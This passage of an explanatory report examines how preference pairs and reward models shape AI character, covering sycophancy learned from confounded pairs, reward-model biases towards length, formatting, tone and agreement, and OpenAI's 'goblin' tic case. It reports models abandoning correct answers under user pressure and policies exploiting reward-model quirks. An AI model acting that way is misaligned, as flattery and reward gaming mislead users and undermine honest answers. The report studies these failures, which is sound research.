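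OLMo picked up this tendency during DPO, and the share of correct answers it abandoned under pressure from the user rose from 12% to 32%. When Blank and colleagues trained it only on the pairs from the two Qwen models, the share was 35%. When they swapped the labels on those pairs, so that the small model's responses counted as chosen, the share fell to 0.6%.

Almost nothing in the pairs explains this behaviour. Only 11 examples in the whole dataset involve a user correcting a fact, and none shows the assistant wrongly giving in. The chosen responses agree with the user's views no more often than the rejected ones do. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the behaviour, so the cause appears to be spread thinly across the whole dataset, where a developer reading the pairs one by one would not find it.

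The contrast between the two models accounts for most of the effect. Training OLMo to imitate only the chosen responses produced less than half of the increase. Pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models also had a weaker effect. Blank and colleagues recommend using writers that are about equally sycophantic.

The experiments covered one behaviour, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But Open Character Training builds its pairs in much the same way, using one strong model, GLM 4.5 Air, to write all the chosen responses and one weak model to write all the rejected ones. A model trained on these pairs to be loving might therefore also pick up habits of GLM 4.5 Air that are unrelated to love.

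### A reward model trained on such pairs

Maiya and colleagues used DPO, so their experiments do not show how a separate reward model would score these pairs. Moehlert (2026) describes an attempt to find out in the blog post *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?* Moehlert used the same method to build pairs for training Llama 3.1 8B to adopt a sycophantic persona. Moehlert first trained Llama to imitate the chosen responses, then trained a reward model on the pairs and used its scores to train Llama further by reinforcement learning.

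The result looked more like a set of mannerisms than a character. The answers became shorter and often began with "A bold". The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell from 3.55 to 2.03.

Moehlert also had the model choose repeatedly between pairs of traits and ranked 144 traits by how often it expressed them. The ranking was almost unrelated to the starting model's, with a correlation of 0.14. After DPO and a further round of supervised training, the correlation with the starting model's ranking was 0.42.

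Moehlert then raised the KL penalty and skipped the imitation stage. The mannerisms disappeared, but the model did not become sycophantic. Moehlert concluded that the reward model was a style classifier that could distinguish GLM's writing from Llama's but could not rank Llama's own answers by sycophancy. This corresponds to the (0, 4) model in the worked example, which scores almost perfectly on its training pairs but gives the policy no useful guidance towards the trait.

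This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Moehlert changed the penalty and the starting point together, and a strong enough penalty would also prevent learning from a good reward model. The post also doesn't report testing the reward model on pairs that set style against sycophancy, which would have checked the explanation directly.

The correlation of 0.14 is also hard to interpret. It comes from 2,000 comparisons, or about 28 per trait, judged by a small model. If a policy has collapsed into a few stock phrases, the ranking may be nearly random because the judge can't tell which trait the policy is expressing.

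The post is also inconsistent about the training data. It describes mixing general helpfulness pairs with the character pairs, but later proposes this mixing as a next step. The difference matters because the GLM style would not mark the winner in helpfulness pairs from another source. The post reports one person's experiment on one persona, and is best read as an example of how the confounding could do damage.

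### Evidence that training reaches the trait

Maiya and colleagues got better results from the same kind of pairs. They too had each model choose between traits before and after training. Traits described in a model's constitution became more common. Opposing traits became rarer, even though the constitutions list only desired behaviour; the loving persona, for instance, became less arrogant. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned the intent of the constitution and not just its wording.

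When a prompt told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, the trained models also stayed in character more often than models that had only been instructed to play the character. A model that had learned only a few stock phrases would probably not have changed so broadly.

However, the preference pairs may explain why the opposing traits declined. GLM 4.5 Air, playing a loving assistant, presumably wrote few arrogant answers, so the chosen responses lacked arrogance even though the constitution never mentioned it. A model could learn to avoid arrogance from the tone of these responses without understanding the constitution's spirit.

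The correlation between the three models' trait rankings also rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The models could have learned the same character, or they could have learned to write like GLM 4.5 Air, which wrote every chosen response. GLM 4.5 Air also judged which traits the models were expressing, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

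The training method may explain some of the difference from Moehlert's result. DPO, as Maiya and colleagues used it, makes the chosen texts themselves more likely, so the policy learns the trait and the marker together. In reinforcement learning, the policy receives only a score, which it can raise with whichever feature is easiest to produce. If this explanation is right, confounded pairs are more dangerous for training a reward model than for DPO.

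Another experiment suggests that the effects of character training can generalize beyond the format of the training examples. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models to avoid risky gambles and compared character training with supervised training, DPO and tie training. In models that learned the character well, the preference for avoiding risk held when the decision was presented differently. Without the menu of options, models trained by the other three methods often answered in the template from their training and staked the whole budget on the gamble. Tie training would probably not prevent this if every training response used the same template, because ties act only on features that differ between the two responses. Character training was not consistently better than the other methods across all the transfer tests.

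### Reward models for role-play

Reward models for role-play offer the closest evidence on whether a score can track how well a message fits a character at all. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which a reward model reads a character profile and a conversation, then picks the better of two possible next messages, so guessing would score 50%. Three trained annotators had compared each pair on points such as staying in character, telling a coherent story and being engaging.

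General-purpose reward models did poorly. The best open one agreed with the annotators 70.6% of the time, and two scored below 50%. CharacterRM, an earlier reward model made for role-play, scored 61.1%, lower than ten of the general-purpose models. Ding and colleagues trained their own model, RoleRM, which scored 88.3%. Its weakest result was 80.3%, on staying in character.

For much of RoleRM's training data, the researchers generated five responses to the same prompt and profile, and people ranked them. Those labels therefore reflect a judgement about the responses and not just their source, which is probably an important difference from the Open Character Training pairs.

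Ding and colleagues' test included comparisons of dialogue from novels and scripts with text from a language model. A reward model might have done well just by recognising which text came from the language model, so they had the language model rephrase the original lines to make the styles more alike.

Their experience is also relevant to pairs of similar quality, such as those Anthropic's 2024 procedure may produce. When they trained only on neighbours in each ranking (best against second best, second against third, and so on), training did not stabilise. Comparing the best and worst responses with the rest worked better, as did using every possible pair. Having several annotators confirm the uncertain judgements improved the results further. Close comparisons seem too noisy for a reward model to learn much from them alone.

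RoleRM shows that a reward model trained on careful human rankings can match people's judgments of character much of the time. But the test does not systematically set a character's substance against its style, so part of that agreement could come from stylistic markers. Ding and colleagues also did not train a policy against RoleRM, so nobody knows how accurate it would remain on responses from an assistant trained to score well on it.

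## How strongly do reward models favour length, formatting and tone?

Many reward models give higher scores to answers that are longer, better formatted or more confident, even when the content is no better. The size of the effect varies by feature and model, and some recent reward models penalise long answers. People also prefer some of these features, so a bias matters most where a reward model's scores differ from human preferences.

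The measurements in this section come from reward models and judge models that scored general quality, not character. But a reward model for warmth or honesty could also favour exclamation marks, agreement and confident phrasing.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a policy's gain in score came from writing longer responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on three datasets: general questions with human judgements (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes (Stack Exchange) and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). Scores and length both rose in all three cases.

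They then sorted the answers from before and after training by length, into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). They compared scores within each band, so that a gain couldn't come from length.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the score gain that did not come from length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
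| Training pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit before training, so the policy could gain less reward there by writing more.

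Longer responses won only slightly more often in the preference pairs, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues measured how confident each reward model was on each training pair. On most pairs, the model scored the two responses almost equally. In most of the pairs it ranked correctly with high confidence, the longer response was the preferred one. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer response higher. The reward models may therefore have learned to rely on length from a fairly small set of easy pairs.

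Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Policies trained this way beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, against 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the real reward models. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers. But such a preference can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy but won just 48% of comparisons. They suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and pushed the policy to write more descriptively.

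Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (roughly 170 to 180 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without a length bias should score the wordier correct answer above the wrong one as often as it does the shorter correct answer.

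The oldest of the five reward models picked the correct answer much more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was wordy, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Across a wider set of prompts, the correlation between score and length for answers to the same prompt averaged only about 0.10 in either direction, far below the values from 2023. The comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ, but length seems to predict score much less well in current reward models than it did in 2023.

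### Formatting

Formatting still has a large effect. In the RM-Bench test set, each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in several styles, so either answer can have the better formatting. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six reward models with 8 billion parameters each. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tests a much larger one, which led a widely used reward model leaderboard in December 2025.

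| How often the reward model picks the correct answer | Correct answer better formatted | Same formatting | Wrong answer better formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, 8 billion parameters | 84–92% | 73–76% | 34–54% |
| One model, 70 billion parameters | 93% | 80% | 52% |

When the wrong answer looked better, the largest model scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and the worst of the smaller models chose the wrong answer about two times in three. Greater size improved the judgement of content, as the middle column shows, but didn't remove the bias towards formatting.

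Shinoda and colleagues also split an ordinary test set by whether the preferred response had more or less of a given marker. The reward model FsfairX matched the label on 91% of pairs where the preferred response had more exclamation marks, but on only 71% of pairs where it had fewer. This gap suggests a bias towards exclamation marks, though the two groups of pairs may differ in many other ways. Markers often occur together, as when Lamparth and colleagues measured a link between length and sycophancy in the responses of eight language models.

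A cleaner test uses counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 pairs for each feature by removing it from responses that contained it, then checked which version each model preferred. An unbiased model would prefer the version with the feature about 50% of the time.

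| Preference for the version with the marker | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge model) | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| Skywork-Critic (judge model) | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% | 60% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% | 29% |

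On this test, FsfairX gives lower scores to responses with exclamation marks. The split test set had suggested the opposite, presumably because responses with more exclamation marks also had more of something else that the model scores highly. A developer who relied on the split test set might have corrected the bias in the wrong direction.

All four models strongly favour bold text, but they differ on nearly everything else. The two judge models favour every marker, while the two reward models penalise some of them. Finding out whether a particular reward model favours emojis or exclamation marks therefore requires testing it. Zhang and colleagues found that the biases of FsfairX largely matched the imbalances in its training data. They also compared chosen and rejected responses in existing datasets and found that both people and GPT-4 tended to choose responses with bold text, lists, exclamation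 marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 favoured these features more strongly than people did, and only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

Very little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every response that contained the marker they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the marker and the rejected response was the same text without it.

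| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had about 72,000 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. These pairs probably have such a strong effect because the two responses differ only in the marker. In an ordinary pair, the reward model can learn from every difference between the responses, but in these it can learn only from the marker. A pipeline that touches up the formatting of its chosen responses could produce such pairs by accident. Even with no bold text in the training data, the reward model slightly preferred bold, so some of the bias may come from the language model it was built on.

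Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against the biased reward models. A policy that kept generating new responses for the reward model to label picked up more of the formatting than one trained once on a fixed set of labelled responses. It used as much formatting after 20,000 pairs as the other policy did after 60,000. Adding a list is usually easier for a policy than improving the content of an answer, so repeated rounds of training lead it to add lists first.

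### Confidence, politeness and agreement

Tone matters too, though researchers have studied it less than formatting. When Sun and colleagues added a few polite phrases to the worse response in each pair of a test set, one reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61%.

Expressed doubt has a larger effect. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer began this way, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge, although an honest assistant that is wrong should at least sound unsure. A developer who combined a reward for honesty with a general reward model like these would be working against part of the trait.

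Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar tendency in several public reward models. For each of many prompts, it compares 64 sampled responses that agreed with a user's misconception with 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on a significant portion of the prompts.

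Reward models also respond slightly to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward model's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, so this kind of style accounts for at most 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses. The effect is about as strong in the newer reward models as in the oldest of the five.

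### Where reward models and people disagree

A reward model's preference for lists is a fault only if people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares reward models' judgements of counterfactual pairs with people's judgements of the same pairs. It covers five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

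For each feature they collected 100 questions and made the pairs in three steps.

1. GPT-4o answers the question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to have more of the feature, for instance more jargon.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the result again to take the feature out.

The pair consists of the texts from steps 2 and 3. Rewriting changes a text in other ways too, so the original answer is left out and both texts in the pair are rewrites.

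Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs, and three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared them. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two figures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of people.

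A reward model's skew should match people's own skew, which may be far from 50%. Even equal skews don't guarantee agreement. If a model and a group of people each prefer the flattering version in half of the pairs, they could agree on every pair or on none.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs. The average hides large differences:

- For structure, the reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but so did people, at nearly the same rate. The two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs.
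- For length, the reward models preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs and people in 34%.
- For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 21%, and the two disagreed on more than half of the pairs.
- For vagueness, the reward models preferred the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did, and again disagreed with them on more than half.
- For sycophancy, the reward models preferred the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Even so, they disagreed with people on about 41% of pairs.

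The bias towards structure is the one that people share most closely, even though its skew of 89.5% makes it look like the worst in the study. Lists may still be harmful, since people judged each answer alone and might tire of lists if every answer had one.

Jargon shows the opposite. The reward models favoured the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is more than twice people's rate, even though it looks almost neutral. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed with people on about 49% of pairs. Their actual disagreement rate was no lower.

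The judge models preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Judge models often supply the labels in character training, as Claude did in Anthropic's 2024 procedure. A reward model trained on such labels would learn the judge's preference for sycophancy even if people don't share it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the preferences. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. In these pairs, people on average mildly disliked the features that the reward model rewarded.

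The difference may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset behind all four reward models, annotators chose the response with jargon 54% of the time when only one of the two had any. In the counterfactual pairs, people chose it only 21% of the time. Different people made the two sets of judgements, but a plausible explanation is that jargon in ordinary data goes with expertise or detail, which people like, and that they prefer plain words when those are held constant. If so, real preference data also confound the trait with its marker.

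These figures have some weaknesses. The published agreement rates imply that all three human raters agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs and about one in five of the sycophancy pairs, so another three raters might have reversed many of the majorities. No model could have reached zero miscalibration against such inconsistent judgements. The researchers labelled the vagueness pairs themselves because these required specialist knowledge. The rewriting also did not always change just one feature. In their published example, the vague answer is also a series of points with headings, so part of the preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by retraining them with added pairs in which the version with the feature is marked as worse.

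### The rise of "rather than"

The methods that detect a preference for length or lists can also detect one for a single phrase. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied "rather than" in research papers on natural language processing. It occurred 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 0.993 times per 1,000 words in 1,821 papers from 2026, about seven times as often. When GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, they used the phrase in every paper and at a still higher rate. GPT-4o, an older model, used it at a rate no higher than that in the 2019 papers.

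Many authors now write with the help of language models, which probably explains much of the rise. To find out why the models use the phrase so much, Zamaraeva and colleagues used four public preference datasets to estimate how much the phrase changed a response's odds of being chosen, after allowing for length.

| Dataset | Who judged | Odds of being chosen, with "rather than" | With "not only … but" |
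|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | × 0.99 | × 1.39 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | × 1.09 | × 1.14 |
| HelpSteer2 | people | × 1.37 | × 1.41 |
| HelpSteer3 | people | × 1.24 | × 1.13 |

People rewarded "rather than" more than the judge models did, so automated judging alone can't explain this habit. The comparison controls only for length, so the responses may also have differed in other ways that raters liked.

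The effects are small, but training can enlarge them. An odds ratio of 1.24 corresponds to a bonus of about 0.22 points in a Bradley-Terry score. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, that bonus would multiply the optimal policy's odds of using the phrase by about 8.6. This is only an illustration, because the penalty and the preference data behind the commercial models are not public.

Zamaraeva and colleagues next tested four open reward models on 424 sentences from the papers. They scored each sentence as written, with its "rather than" clause deleted, and with that clause replaced by one of the same length without a contrast. The reward models scored the original higher than the shortened sentence in 76% to 89% of cases. Most of this preference was for more text, since the replacement clause accounted for 54% to 70% of the gain in score. But the original also scored higher than the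 version with the replacement in 67% to 71% of cases. Because each sentence had only one replacement, this difference may reflect the content of the original clause and not its contrastive form. For sentences from 2019, the preference over the replacement was clear in only two of the four models.

Instructing a model to be honest also makes it more likely to use phrases such as "rather than". The responses in UltraFeedback came from models instructed to follow a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, so a difference between the groups is an effect of the instruction. Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction multiplied the odds of "rather than" by 1.15 and of "not X but Y" by 1.34, but it multiplied the odds of the more emphatic "not only … but" by 0.68. Zamaraeva and colleagues think that a model can easily appear careful by mentioning a stronger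 claim and declining to make it. If so, the phrase is a marker of honesty. The models date from 2023 and the experiment only changed their instructions, so it doesn't show what happens when models are rewarded for honesty in training.

One result counts against the idea that preference training creates the habit. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of its post-training. Zamaraeva and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter versions from three stages write papers: supervised training, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

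| "Rather than" per 1,000 words | Supervised training | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers based on 45 abstracts from 2019 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Papers based on 46 abstracts from 2026 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

"Rather than" did not become more common overall after preference training, and it became rarer for the 2026 abstracts. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that post-training does not necessarily produce the habit, and they suspect that the preference data and objectives used for commercial models are responsible. But the test is weak. Tülu 3 wrote short papers with only a handful of uses at each stage, and its preference data favoured the phrase only slightly (an odds ratio of 1.09). By the same calculation as before, this would little more than double the odds of using the phrase, which could easily go unnoticed in so few papers. The link between preference data and the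 rise of "rather than" therefore remains a well-supported conjecture.

### Why comparing single responses misses repetition

Most uses of "rather than" are fine on their own. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses without knowing which year each came from. Both found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying. In a sample of 2026 uses, one found 11.5% annoying and the other 8.3%, though they seldom agreed on which ones. But the median 2026 paper contains six uses. If each has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.885⁶, or about 52%. So a judge who sees a single use will usually have no complaint, even though a reader of the whole paper probably will.

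This estimate treats each use as equally annoying however many came before it. Repetition may also make each further use worse, and preference pairs cannot capture that cost at all. Suppose a user reads 100 answers from an assistant, and a proportion p of them contain a certain playful phrase. Each use adds 1 point of enjoyment. Each pair of answers that both contain it costs 0.1 points, because the later one reminds the user of the earlier one. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 answers, so on average:

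value to the user = 100p − 0.1 × 4,950p² = 100p − 495p²

The value is highest, at about 5 points, when about one answer in ten contains the phrase. It drops to almost zero at one answer in five, and to −395 if every answer contains the phrase.

A judge comparing two separate answers sees only the 1 point of enjoyment and would make the same choice if repetition did no harm or ten times as much, so collecting more pairs or using more careful judges would not help.

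The reward model has the same limitation even if it scores every answer perfectly. A policy's expected score is an average over separate answers, so the phrase adds the bonus multiplied by p. This contribution grows in a straight line and is highest at p = 1. The user's value curves downwards because it depends on several answers at once, and a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't reproduce that curve.

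The KL penalty discourages any large change in how often the policy uses the phrase, but it would discourage a useful new habit just as much.

Repetition is easier to catch within one answer than across conversations. A judge reading a long response can notice a repeated phrase and penalise it, but to catch repetition across conversations, the judge would have to see many of the policy's answers together.

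## What happened when OpenAI rewarded a nerdy personality?

In late 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins and gremlins more and more often, usually as metaphors. It later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage one of ChatGPT's personalities. Most of the evidence so far has come from experiments on general quality, but this case involves a reward for character in a widely used product. Nearly all the figures come from OpenAI's April 2026 account, and outsiders can't check them against the underlying data.

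ChatGPT users can choose a personality, such as Friendly, Cynical or Professional. Until March 2026 they could also choose Nerdy, which placed a system prompt (a set of instructions) before the conversation. The prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension with playful language and enjoys the strangeness of the world. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward signal designed to encourage this personality. The prompt affected only the users who chose Nerdy, but the training changed weights that every ChatGPT personality shares.

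### How OpenAI noticed

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

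The increase with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, was larger. In a Hacker News post titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation, in phrases such as "legal goblins". OpenAI looked again and found that the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

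OpenAI also compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 for each personality. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) and the magazine PC Gamer reported these values from its chart:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
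| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | little change or a slight fall | about 1 |

A prompt that asks for playful language would produce some playful creatures, but it can't explain a fortyfold increase unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt between the two models. OpenAI rejected the idea that the models were just following an internet trend, because a trend should have affected the personalities more evenly.

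Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, fairly objects that OpenAI left out the absolute rates and the confidence intervals. A fortyfold increase could mean going from 1 answer in 100,000 to 40 in 100,000, or from 1 in 100 to 40 in 100. OpenAI's figures do imply a rough limit, because even if Nerdy answers averaged one use of "goblin" each, all other answers would have averaged only about 1.3 per 100. So for most users the word was probably uncommon in any single answer, though it could still turn up regularly over many long conversations.

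### The audit of the rewards

OpenAI suspected that part of its personality training was amplifying the words "goblin" and "gremlin". During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's outputs with several reward signals. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because fantasy stories mention goblins more often than answers to tax questions do, and may also get different scores for unrelated reasons.

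The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it scored outputs with creature words higher than outputs without them.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of individual comparisons, and it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. If there were 21 datasets, the smallest number that fits the figure, the creature words could have raised scores by an average of 0.1 points in 16 of them and lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points in the other five. The share would still be 76.2%, but the average effect across all the datasets would be slightly negative. OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high", which suggests a substantial positive effect, but it doesn't say how large.

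Even a small effect on the reward could have been enough. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, a bonus of about 0.37 points would make a rare word forty times as common. OpenAI has not published its penalty or the scale of its rewards.

OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets it used or how many reward signals it compared, and both affect how strong the evidence is. If there were only 21 datasets and each was equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would favour the creature words about 1.3% of the time. That would be strong evidence that the reward favoured those words if OpenAI had chosen in advance to test only that reward. But if it had compared 20 independent reward signals, at least one would do this well by luck almost a quarter of the time. The traffic figures make the audit more convincing because they had already pointed to Nerdy.

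It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and a reward for a playful personality should score them highly for that. Comparisons of this kind can mislead, as they did for FsfairX and exclamation marks. OpenAI does not report replacing "little goblin" with "little problem" in the same answers and scoring them again, which would have tested this.

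Reinforcement learning could have spread the word in either case, because it makes an entire high-scoring output more likely, including words that contributed nothing to the score. If the reward favoured playfulness and goblins only appeared alongside it, dropping the goblins would not have changed the reward, so training would not have pushed the policy to drop them.

OpenAI hasn't explained how it built the reward. It could have been a reward model trained on preference pairs, a judge model with a description of the Nerdy personality in its prompt, or something else. The case is therefore good evidence that a score for character can favour a marker, but it can't show that preference pairs caused the problem. In Northeastern Global News, Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, attributes the rewards to user feedback, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention that as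 the source.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but other personalities also began to mention goblins. To see whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The absolute rates could still have been very different. For example, a rise from 2% to 10% of answers with the prompt and a rise from 0.02% to 0.1% without it would both be fivefold.

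This result is hard to reconcile with the table above, where mentions rose about fortyfold for Nerdy but only 1.6-fold for Default. OpenAI doesn't discuss the difference. This result comes from samples taken during training, while the table compares two finished models answering real users. Other stages of training may have reduced the habit in ordinary conversation, or Default users may ask about subjects where metaphors are less likely.

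In the finished product, the creature words spread most in the personalities with an informal or humorous tone and hardly at all in Efficient and Professional. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the blogger's chats, where the words appeared in casual conversation but never in Codex, which the blogger addresses in an authoritative voice. This suggests that the model learned to associate the words with a casual or playful register, which the Nerdy prompt brought out most strongly.

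OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. That is probably right, but the tracking alone can't establish it, because other rewards in the same training could also have increased mentions in the samples without the Nerdy prompt. Training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward would have separated these explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing this. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes a later experiment on this kind of spread, which trains goblin mentions under the plain prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and also uses other prompts, one of which begins with the opening words of the Nerdy prompt.

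The habit could also spread through training data. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the outputs it generates during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those outputs as examples for supervised training.
5. The model learns from the examples to use the word even more readily.

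OpenAI searched the supervised training data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

A model that imitates examples tends to use a word about as often as the examples do. The word becomes more common only if something else pushes it up, such as a continuing reward or a selection of examples that contains more goblins than ordinary answers do. Suppose a tenth of the examples came from Nerdy conversations, and OpenAI removed the Nerdy prompt before training on them. Nerdy used "goblin" about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT, so the examples would contain it nearly nine times as often as ordinary answers (0.1 × 78 + 0.9 = 8.7). A model that imitated them would then mention goblins in conversations with no nerdy instructions.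 OpenAI hasn't published the actual mixture or measured how much of the spread came from this reuse of data.

### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, as one would expect if the personality's prompt had triggered most of them. Retiring the personality didn't change the model's weights, so OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words.

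These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its supervised training examples already contained the words. OpenAI may also have trained it with the Nerdy reward, though the company doesn't say so.

OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company added an instruction telling the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reported that the instruction became public in a file OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026),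 the public discussion that followed prompted OpenAI to publish its explanation.

Jeremy Laird of PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid" that left the root cause in place. That is true of the instruction, which suppresses the words only while it is in the prompt. OpenAI published a command to remove it for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again. But OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data to prevent the habit in later models, and the criticism doesn't apply to those changes.

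Riedl criticizes the pace of development, saying that companies train models for months, have limited time to test them and may discover an unwanted habit only after training has finished. The timeline supports this. OpenAI had measured an increase in November but did not identify the reward until after GPT-5.4, when the next model was already in training.

### Where did the creature words come from?

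OpenAI's explanation begins with a reward that favoured creature words. It doesn't explain why the reward favoured them or why the model was using them in the first place. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces, so the model must already have mentioned goblins at least a few times.

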